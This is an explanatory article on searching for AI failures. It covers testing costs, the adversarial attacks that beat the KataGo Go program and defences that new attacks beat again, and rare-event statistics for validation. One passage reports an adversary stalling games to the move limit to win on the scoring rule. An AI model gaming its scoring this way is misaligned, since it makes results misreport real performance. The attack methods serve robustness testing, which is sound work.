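# Cheap simulation and repeatable queries as conditions for finding AI failures

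## What a search for AI failures needs

Failure search is a way of testing an AI system in which the tester uses the results of earlier tests to choose new ones, until the system breaks a stated requirement. The requirement might be to win a game or to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Engineers have run such searches on game-playing programs, driving software and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, using methods that have much in common. However, the resources a search needs vary greatly with the system under test.

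A Go program is about the easiest kind of AI to search for failures. A tester with enough hardware can play it a million times overnight, reset the board after every game and read the result off the final position. A program that recommends a treatment for a particular patient is close to the hardest. The patient can follow the advice only once. If he gets worse, nobody can return him to his earlier condition to see whether another drug would have worked, and if he gets better, the drug may not be the reason.

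Simulating millions of games overnight is realistic, but it takes a lot of hardware. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the training of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games at once. The chess version played about 44 million games in about nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Exposing a flaw in an opponent can take more computation per game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor for the million games that revealed a weakness in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. About 4,450 such processors would do this in twelve hours.

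### The test loop

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical requirement for software that warns pilots of a coming collision: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

The tester first chooses a test, which here is a flight path for the other aircraft and perhaps some sensor noise, and then places both aircraft at their starting positions in a simulator. The software receives the sensor readings and returns an instruction, such as to climb. Requesting the system's output on a chosen input in this way is called a query. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward a little, which changes the readings, and queries the software again. One run from a starting state to an outcome is called a rollout, and it may contain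 hundreds of queries.

When the rollout ends, a judge decides whether the test counts as a failure. Here the judge is a rule that compares distances, but in other searches it may be an experiment, a person or another model. The tester then uses the result to choose the next test. If the aircraft passed 900 feet apart on one path and 600 feet apart on a slightly different one, the tester tries more paths similar to the second.

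A guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, whereas in blind sampling the tester draws each test at random from expected use. Guidance matters because a failure usually takes a sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With three options at each of 50 moments, there are 3^50 possible tests, or about 7 × 10^23.

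Corso and colleagues write x for the sequence of disturbances, f(x) for the resulting course of events, and ψ for the requirement. The tester looks for an x such that f(x) ∉ ψ, meaning that the events violate the requirement. This notation assumes that the system and its world stay fixed, so that x alone determines the outcome. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) relax this assumption by writing the outcome as c(x, Z), which equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Z represents all the randomness that the tester neither controls nor observes. Each test then has a probability of failure, P(c(x, Z) = 1), so a test that passes once may fail when repeated.

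### Five conditions that make the loop cheap

Repeated testing for AI failures takes little time and effort when the tester can query an unchanging system freely, reset and replay its environment, and run that environment faster than real time. The tester also needs a judge that evaluates each result immediately and correctly, and the failures must do no lasting harm.

A frozen system is one whose weights and settings stay the same throughout the tests. If they change, an attack that almost worked may no longer be close to working, and the tester has to start again. Free querying lets the tester see how the system responds to any position, which gives more information than finished games alone. Wang and colleagues had grey-box access to KataGo, meaning they could run its network on any position but could not see its weights. Their attacking program used this access to predict KataGo's replies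 while planning its own moves.

Resetting the world means returning it to a chosen earlier state before the next test. Replaying means running the same test again, exactly or with one thing changed, to find out what caused a failure. Search methods differ in how much control over the simulator they need. Planning methods, which build up a tree of partial scenarios, mostly rely on exact replay or on starting the simulator in a state the tester chooses, as Corso and colleagues explain. Many reinforcement-learning methods, in which a program learns by trial and error how to disturb the world, need only a simulator that can restart and step forward. Sometimes very little access is enough. The Stanford AI Lab describes a search that found failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system even though the testers could not see the simulator's state and controlled events only through the seed of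 a random-number generator.

The faster each trial runs, the more searching fits into a project. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid robot that had to stand without falling. Blind sampling took about 110,000 rollouts to produce one fall, or 77 hours at two and a half seconds per rollout. Go is normally fast to simulate, but it becomes slow if the program searches long enough before each move. At ten million search steps per move, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at that setting.

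Judging is trivial in a board game because the rules determine who has won. Elsewhere, how easy it is depends largely on how the tester words the requirement. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens. One recorded near-collision can refute a safety property, but no finite record can refute the claim that a patient will eventually recover, unless someone sets a deadline. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on which tasks AI can learn, Wei asks for verdicts that take seconds, cover many attempts at once and contain little noise. He contrasts this with a new diet, which anyone can propose in a moment but which takes years to verify.

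Wei also wants graded test results. For example, testers can use the miss distance between two aircraft to see how close a test came to a collision. The humanoid test recorded only whether the humanoid fell. That gave so little guidance that Uesato and colleagues had to use records from earlier in its training, when it fell more often.

A search for AI failures needs trials in which failing does no harm. This is easy to forget with board games, because losing a game of Go injures nobody. Corso and colleagues give the danger of real-world testing as one reason to use simulators.

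Training an AI system has much the same requirements as searching for its failures, because a failure search often consists of training an attacker. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that a training environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that a new attempt can start, many attempts can run, and an automatic process can score them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Unlike a failure search, training does not require the system to stay fixed, since its purpose is to change the system. Neither Karpathy's list nor Wei's requires failures to be harmless.

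### What a search costs

The cost of a search is the number of tests times the cost of one test:

C = N × (c_query + c_run + c_judge + c_harm)

N is the number of tests, and the terms in brackets are the average costs of querying the system, running the world it is tested in, judging the outcome, and repairing or bearing any damage.

Guided search reduces N, the number of rollouts per failure. For the humanoid, it cut N from about 110,000 to 33, which saved days in simulation. On a physical robot, each test might take five minutes, including the time to let the robot fall, check it and stand it up again. At that rate, finding one failure would take about 382 days of uninterrupted work with blind sampling and less than three hours with guided search.

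The computing needed for one test can also change within a single project. Wang and colleagues found a simpler flaw in KataGo with 91,800 games, at about 19 processor-seconds a game. Their later, million-game search took about 190 processor-seconds a game, because they made KataGo look further ahead as the attacker improved. Eleven times as many games took 109 times as much computing. For tests outside simulation, Uesato and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from running and supervising the system, as when a test car needs a human driver. Simulators can also take a lot of computing to run, as Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*.

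Guided search does not reduce the expected harm of finding a failure in the real world, because the tester must cause a failure to find one. Suppose each failure causes a loss L, and a fraction p of the tests end in failure. Finding one failure then takes 1/p tests on average, so the expected damage is (1/p) × p × L = L. Guided search raises p, which saves computing and labour, but the expected damage stays the same because p cancels.

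### Four cases

| | Free queries, frozen system | Reset and replay | Faster than real time | Prompt, correct judge | No lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-driving car | Yes, for the software | Only in simulation | Only in simulation | Mostly: a crash is plain, fault less so | Only in simulation |
| Treatment policy for patients | Yes | No | No | No | No |
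| Language-model agent with internet access | Partly: queries cost money, and the provider may update the model | Partly: its own machine, not other people's | Partly | Partly: someone may have to read long logs | Only if isolated |

In a simulator, searching for a self-driving car's failures is nearly as convenient as searching for a Go program's, provided that the simulator resembles the road. On a real road, the tester still has the software and can still recognize most failures, but can't run many tests quickly or repeat one exactly.

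The treatment policy's "yes" in the first column is less useful than it looks. A tester can run the policy on a million patient records in an afternoon, but this produces only recommendations, not the outcomes of following them. Some engineers try to fill such gaps with a learned simulator, a model trained on recorded data to predict what happens after an action, but the simulator's errors then affect the test results.

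The agent meets these conditions only in part. A tester can restore the agent's virtual machine in a moment, but cannot recall an email the agent has sent to a stranger or control how quickly other people's websites respond. Cutting the agent off from the internet restores most of the conditions, but the test environment then differs from the one where the agent will work.

### Three aims, three numbers of tests

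How large N has to be depends on what the tester wants to know. The least demanding aim is to find one failure, which Corso and colleagues call falsification. They treat the search for the most likely failure, the one that ordinary use would produce soonest, as closely related. A single example proves that a flaw exists and gives engineers something to repair, but it doesn't show how often the flaw will matter.

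Estimating how often failures occur takes more than finding one. To get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate, with 95 per cent reliability, Uesato and colleagues needed 510,000 rollouts with blind sampling and 15,000 when they guided the sampling towards likely failures. Guided tests produce failures far more often than ordinary use does (for the humanoid, one in 33 tests against one in 110,000), so the tester has to weight each result by how likely that situation is in ordinary use.

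The remaining aim is to show that failures are rarer than some limit. Regulators and insurers will often want this, and it can require the most testing, because the evidence consists mainly of tests in which nothing happened. With blind sampling, a tester needs at least 1/ε tests to be confident that the failure rate is below a limit ε. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to show that its car is good enough, which would take a single car about 228 years of driving day and night at 50 miles an hour. To show that a treatment policy makes a fatal error in fewer than one patient in 10,000, a hospital would have to follow at least 10,000 patients, each for as long as the error takes to show.

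A search that stops early can miss failures. The humanoid's training used fewer than 300,000 rollouts, and even an unguided test of that length would have had more than a 5 per cent chance of finding no falls. Guided search makes such a miss less likely, but the Stanford AI Lab leaves open how much a search that finds no failures proves about safety.

### Why superhuman ability raises the stakes

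An expert can find a weak system's failures by reading its decisions, without waiting for their consequences. This stops working as the system becomes better than the expert, because the expert's disagreement is no longer good evidence of an error. Suppose a treatment policy makes 1,000 decisions, one of them wrong, and a good doctor objects to 100, including the wrong one. Then 99 of the doctor's objections are mistaken, and a tester has to see what happens to the patients to find the correct one, because rereading the decisions won't reveal it.

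The system's own confidence may not help in finding its failures. In the games that KataGo lost to the attack, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost a large group of stones.

Go partly supports this argument. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before their search. However, a human player would have avoided the blunders, and a Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and then beat strong programs without computer help. People could recognise the mistake once they knew from a lost game where to look. A treatment policy may not give them that chance, because a bad outcome can appear years later and be hard to separate from everything else that has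 happened to the patient.

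## How millions of cheap games exposed a flaw in Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without any search plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is stronger than any human once it searches more than about 128 steps per move. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was bound to have weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game with about 10^172 positions,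 but self-play should already have removed the ones that are easy to find.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

To find KataGo's failures, researchers trained a second Go program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's network was small and needed about a forty-eighth of the computing that KataGo's network uses to evaluate a position. It started with random weights because the researchers' grey-box access did not let them copy KataGo's.

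Before each move, the adversary ran a tree search of 600 steps. Each step follows a line of play down the tree until it reaches a new position, and adds that position to the tree. Where the adversary is to move, the line continues with the move c that has the highest value of

V(c) + α × P(c) × √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions already explored after c, and P(c) is the probability that the adversary's own network gives c. S is the number of positions explored from the current point in the tree, and S(c) is the number explored after c. The first term favours moves that have gone well so far, and the second favours promising moves that the search has hardly tried. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

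When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it queries KataGo's network and draws a reply from the returned probabilities. An ordinary Go program would use its own network to guess the reply. Because the players alternate, roughly half of the 600 search steps for each move need such a query. A game in which the adversary makes 150 moves takes about 45,000 queries, not counting the computation KataGo uses to choose its own moves.

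These queries show how KataGo's network would play without search, which only approximates how the full program plays. A more accurate version of the attack runs KataGo's whole search for every simulated reply, but this multiplies the computation by the number of steps KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues found that simulating the network alone was usually good enough. They also examined five games in which the adversary had blundered from a winning position. Simulating part of KataGo's search led the adversary to the right move in all five, although one required 100,000 simulated steps per reply.

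A random player almost always loses to KataGo, so at first the adversary had no wins to learn from. Like the humanoid's testers, Wang and colleagues turned to earlier versions of the system, which were available because KataGo's developers publish its entire training history. The adversary trained to face the longest search started against a very early KataGo that used no search. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version, and so on through eleven networks. After that it played only the newest network, which searched 2 steps per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. The adversary had to win three quarters of its games before each increase.

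### The pass attack and its patch

The team first trained an adversary against a shorter curriculum of six networks, all without tree search. It beat the newest network in 99.9 per cent of games. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, as if the game were already won. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and wins on points.

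The trick depends on how the rules count territory. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. The rules that computer programs commonly use leave them on the board, and KataGo gets no points for an empty area that also touches enemy stones. KataGo had trained under these rules among others, and Wang and colleagues set it to play by them with its optional features for human-style play turned off. They therefore reject some people's conclusion that KataGo had merely played as a human would. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and predicted a winning margin of about 134 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86.

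The patch was a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves were inside territory that it could not lose. The pass adversary then lost all 1,600 test games against the patched program. Even without the patch, the attack no longer worked at all once KataGo searched just 32 steps per move.

The patch also introduced a new failure. Some positions are standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patch prevented KataGo from passing there, so it moved and lost its stones. The team discovered this when another adversary, trained from a different starting point, learned to set up such standoffs.

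### The cyclic attack

Repeating the search against the patched KataGo revealed a much more serious flaw. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary placed the bait at move 20 and began to surround the ring at about move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a person who had played for only a few months might find. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

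The adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo's patched network without search. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It also won 97.3 per cent against the unpatched program at that setting, so it did not depend on an oddity of the patch. More search helped KataGo only somewhat, as the adversary still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million steps per move and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million.

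David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network miscounts the empty points next to a group when the group forms a ring. As information travels around the ring, the network may count the same points repeatedly and so rate the group as very safe. The team tested the role of the ring by changing a single stone, or a pair of neighbouring stones, to break the ring while keeping the score and the best move practically the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

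About 40 per cent of the way through its training, the adversary was beating networks without search by a different method, which left many of its own stones open to capture while KataGo's main group ran out of empty points. That method hardly ever worked against a KataGo that searched 4,096 steps. Rings became the adversary's main strategy at about the halfway point, but it learned only towards the end to set the trap far enough in advance that KataGo's search missed it.

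### What the games cost

The table gives the computing time Wang and colleagues report. A GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for one day. The last column shows how long the games would take at one hour each, played one after another without a break.

| | Games | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's games | Share of KataGo's training compute | At one hour a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary | 91,800 | 20.4 | 0.16% | 0.13% | 10.5 years |
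| Cyclic adversary | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 1.8% | 14.0% | 115 years |
| KataGo's own training | 56.6 million | at least 15,881 | 100% | 100% | about 6,460 years |

Playing the games on one physical board at human speed would take 1.01 million hours, or about 115 years, so no tester would have attempted it.

The cyclic adversary's share of compute was far larger than its share of games because KataGo searched up to 131,072 steps per move in the late games. Much of that compute was used after the flaw was already clear. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent as much compute as KataGo, won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 steps per move.

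For the first few hundred GPU-days, the adversary made little progress against a KataGo that used search, and then it improved abruptly. A tester who stopped at 300 GPU-days might well have wrongly reported that search protects KataGo.

### What each condition contributed

Freezing KataGo let the adversary specialise. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the updated KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues spent another 1,155 GPU-days adapting the adversary, which raised its win rate to 47 per cent against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search. The adapted adversary won only 56 per cent of its games against the old KataGo, down from 97 per cent before the adaptation.

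Unrestricted queries to the opponent matter more for finding a trap than for learning ordinary good play, because a trap works only if the opponent gives particular replies. Each game took little compute and many copies of KataGo could run at once, so the search could continue through the long stretch without progress.

The adversary used resets within games as well as between them. Each step of its tree search tries a line of play and then returns to the current position, so the adversary reset its simulated game hundreds of times per move. Resets also helped explain the failures afterwards. The team took ten lost games back to KataGo's last chance to win and let it search longer. With 500,000 steps, it found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. In five harder positions, from games in which KataGo had searched a million steps per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion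 steps.

A tester who can set up any position does not need to train an opponent. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added two well-chosen moves to a board and made KataGo play badly when it searched fewer than 50 steps. Wang and colleagues, who recount this result, object that the input is unrealistic because the move history implies that KataGo chose a poor move on its previous turn. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search of this general kind that needs less computation and looks for varied situations in which an agent makes mistakes. It requires no training, whereas the KataGo attack uses a computationally heavy tree search. An adversary that has to play from the empty board needs more computation, but each of its wins proves that an opponent can cause the failure.

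The final score determined the winner of each game, so judging the results took no extra work. KataGo's losses did no harm, though there were probably hundreds of thousands of them during the search, because the adversary advanced to a stronger opponent only after winning at least half of its recent games.

Ordinary use was a poor way to find the flaw because large rings of stones are rare in normal play. Neither KataGo's 56.6 million training games nor its years of public use had removed the flaw.

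### Reusing the flaw

Once the team knew the flaw, they needed very few games to exploit it again. Their Go expert learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games on a public Go server against a version of KataGo set up by other people, the strongest program available there at the time. He also won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. At one hour a game, his 15 games would take less than a day, while the games in the search would take 115 years. This comparison leaves out his practice and the years it took him to become an expert.

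The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. The paper's own evidence comes from the expert, but it also reports that other people have since used the attack successfully against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. A tester can therefore search for a flaw in a program they can query freely and then try it on one they cannot.

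The adversary transferred to other Go programs much less well than the idea behind it did. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary's tree search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often planned for moves that the other programs didn't play. The expert understood the purpose of the trap and could adapt it to the opponent, but the adversary has little general skill at Go. It ranked at about novice level when it played the public on the same server.

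### Three defences, each beaten by a new search

A known flaw is easy to exploit repeatedly, which also helps defenders because they can train on examples of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this or two other defences could protect a Go program from new adversaries as well as old ones in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025).

The first defence, which Wu had already begun, was to have KataGo practise from positions that contain the attack. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. If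 the convolutional design had caused the flaw, this change should have removed it.

The figures below come from the full version of the study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The last column compares all the computing used for the adversary, including the older adversaries it was built on, with the computing used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of compute |
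|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same program | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
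| Same program | Same adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same program | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack, which was new, induces KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, after which a rule against repeating positions stops it from taking a stone back. Like the separately trained adversary in the table, the attack worked poorly when KataGo searched much longer. The other attacks were variations on the ring. According to Tseng and colleagues, the differences between them hardly matter to a human, but a version of KataGo that had learned to handle some rings still lost to others.

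The adversary's compute was 467 per cent of the transformer's, mostly because the transformer had received only 563 GPU-days of training. Of the adversary's compute, 2,223 GPU-days had already been spent on the original cyclic adversary, and only 409 were new. Even before this extra training, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 steps. Including earlier training also overstates the compute needed to attack the May 2024 program. The researchers started from an older adversary and needed only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train the defended program. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a hybrid of the two network designs in *ResTNet*, and Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid was more robust but still vulnerable to a set of ring positions.

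Defending against a known attack took much less computing power than finding the next one. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The same was true of the main KataGo program. After Wu added positions from two new attacks to its training in early 2024, one attack's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent and the other's from 91 per cent to zero.

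A failed search was weak evidence that a defence had worked. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against all but KataGo's weakest settings, but the ninth adversary beat all the earlier versions too, even at 4,096 steps per move. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining the first method that somewhat worked.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended reinforcement learning agents against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. The sets of attackers that ranked in the top 5 per cent against each agent overlapped little. A tester who reuses the settings that broke the last version of an agent may therefore overestimate how robust the new version is.

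The researchers also had to fix how unfinished games were scored. While training the gift adversary, they noticed that it was dragging out games until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. An adversary could have learned to win by reaching the limit in a position it would have lost if play had continued. The researchers first counted such games as losses for the adversary, which reduced their share from 59 to 22 per cent. They then raised the penalty above that for an ordinary defeat, and such games disappeared.

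### Whether Go programs are unusually fragile

Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, most likely because they learn through self-play. A program trained this way meets only opponents with its own strengths and blind spots, so it may never have to learn how to judge a position that neither side creates. The transformer results rule out the convolutional design as the cause, which leaves self-play as a likely candidate. Methods that train against a varied population of opponents may do better, and programs for poker and Stratego have used methods that aim more directly at play nobody can exploit.

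Other features of Go should make its programs more robust than most. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go programs are far better than people on average, and that an opponent can affect them only through a limited set of legal moves. Resisting hostile opponents is also part of playing Go well, while an image classifier may have to give up some ordinary accuracy to resist attacks. Board size matters as well. The new attacks in the full study worked only on boards of 11 by 11 points or larger, and KataGo plays close to perfectly on very small ones. Few tasks outside games are small enough to be done almost perfectly, so in this respect most resemble Go on a large board.

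Some evidence comes from other programs, but most of it also concerns systems trained by self-play. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero that played Go. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90 per cent of games when the program used no search and 65 per cent when it searched 800 steps per move. They place the program's strength somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. Earlier, in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues found attacks of this kind on simulated humanoids, which also learned by self-play but were less capable than people. A different method, testing chess engines for contradictory evaluations, has also found errors.

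A flaw gets onto a list of known flaws only if it exists and somebody finds it, so a long list for Go programs and a short one for medical treatment policies would not show that Go programs are more fragile. Suppose half of all Go programs and half of all treatment policies have a flaw as serious as the ring, and a search would find it in nine out of ten flawed Go programs but in only one out of a hundred flawed policies. Testers would report flaws in 45 per cent of the Go programs and 0.5 per cent of the policies, although both are equally fragile.

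This argument weakens the case for trusting a system on the grounds that nobody has found anything wrong with it, since users of KataGo could have trusted it for the same reason until 2022. It doesn't show that treatment policies have such flaws, and the win rates against KataGo can't be used to estimate how often other systems would fail.

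## How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

Blind sampling, which draws tests at random from expected use, doesn't require knowing where the failures are, but it can take a great many tests to find a rare one.

### Blind sampling and the 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of ordinary situations, and the tests are independent of one another. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

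1 − (1 − p)^n

This chance reaches 95 per cent when (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05, at n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the tester needs about 3/p tests.

If p is one in a million, this means about 3 million tests, which take 35 days at one a second and more than 8,000 years at one a day. A tester who stops after a million tests still has a 37 per cent chance of having seen no failure.

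A tester who doesn't know p can also run the calculation in reverse. After n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. At that confidence, 300 tests without a failure limit the rate to about 1 per cent, and 3,000 limit it to about 0.1 per cent. The rule holds only if the tests resemble ordinary use, the system stays the same and the judge notices every failure. If the judge misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the true rate doubles to about 6/n.

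### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

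Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate a rate to within a fraction δ of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence, a tester has to observe about (1.96/δ)² failures, however rare they are. For a margin of 20 per cent, that is 96 failures. At the death rate of human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years. Cars with half that death rate would have to drive twice as far.

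Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to compare the injury rate of self-driving cars with that of human drivers. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had driven 1.3 million miles in six years and been in 11 crashes, which was too little driving to compare either injury or death rates.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

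Some requirements are far stricter than the human death rate on the road. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the usual requirement for civil airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

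They ask what a tester who knows nothing else about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. The tester can be 95 per cent sure only of the next 53 hours. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the program would first have to pass a billion hours of testing without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

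Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers know things about their software besides test results, but they calculate that this knowledge would have to supply nearly all the confidence in its reliability. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 hours of testing can claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours only if they practically believed that claim before starting.

Such a belief could come from a company's track record or from a mathematical proof. If a company's development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, the same kind of reasoning still leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't be reliable enough. A proof can establish that a program matches its formal description, but the description may misrepresent the world in which the program runs. Combining these kinds of evidence helps somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

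Bridge builders can load a bridge beyond anything it will carry in use and then trust it with lighter traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software doesn't allow this inference, because it fails on particular combinations of events and not simply when some stress becomes too great. KataGo's ring flaw shows that learned systems can fail this way too.

Finding and repairing faults has diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing had revealed the common faults early, and the remaining ones were rare. Each repair could also introduce a new fault, so a tester could not simply rely on tests run before the repair. The problem is worse for neural networks, because retraining can change every weight at once.

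They advise designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such extreme figures. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did this by ruling out any assumption that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 tests without a failure could support a claim that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands.

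### Making failures common and correcting for it

A tester who can control the test conditions doesn't have to wait for rare events to happen. Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian only if three things happen in order: glare blinds its camera, a pedestrian steps into the road, and the brakes respond late. If each has a probability of 0.01 and they are independent, the car hits a pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of ordinary runs, or one in a million.

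In importance sampling, the tester makes the dangerous events more frequent and then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose the tester sets the probability of each disturbance to 0.5, so that all three occur in one run out of eight. Each disturbance is then 50 times as frequent as in ordinary use, so each crash counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 of a crash. Multiplying 1/8 by 0.000008 gives one in a million, which is the true rate.

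The general formula for the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ended in failure and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that test in ordinary use, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered conditions. To measure the crash rate to within 20 per cent, blind sampling needs about 96 crashes and therefore 96 million runs. Importance sampling needs about 670 runs.

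This saving depends on the tester knowing which disturbances matter. Suppose the simulator has 21 disturbances, each with a probability of 0.01, and the tester raises all of them to 0.5. One run in eight still crashes, so finding a failure is as easy as before, but the weight of each crash includes a factor for each of the 18 irrelevant disturbances, 1.98 if it was absent and 0.02 if it was present. Because a few crashes get very large weights while most get almost none, the estimate takes about one and a half times as many runs as blind sampling. With 50 disturbances, it would take hundreds of millions of times as many.

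A cause of failure that the altered tests rarely produce is more dangerous, because the tester may not notice that anything is wrong. Suppose another kind of crash also happens once in a million ordinary runs but only once in a billion altered ones. In 670 altered runs the tester will almost certainly miss it and report half the true crash rate. In about one study in 1.5 million, the tester would see this crash, give it a weight of 1,000 and report an impossible crash rate of about 150 per cent. The method is still unbiased, because over many repetitions of the study these rare overestimates would make up for all the estimates that were too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

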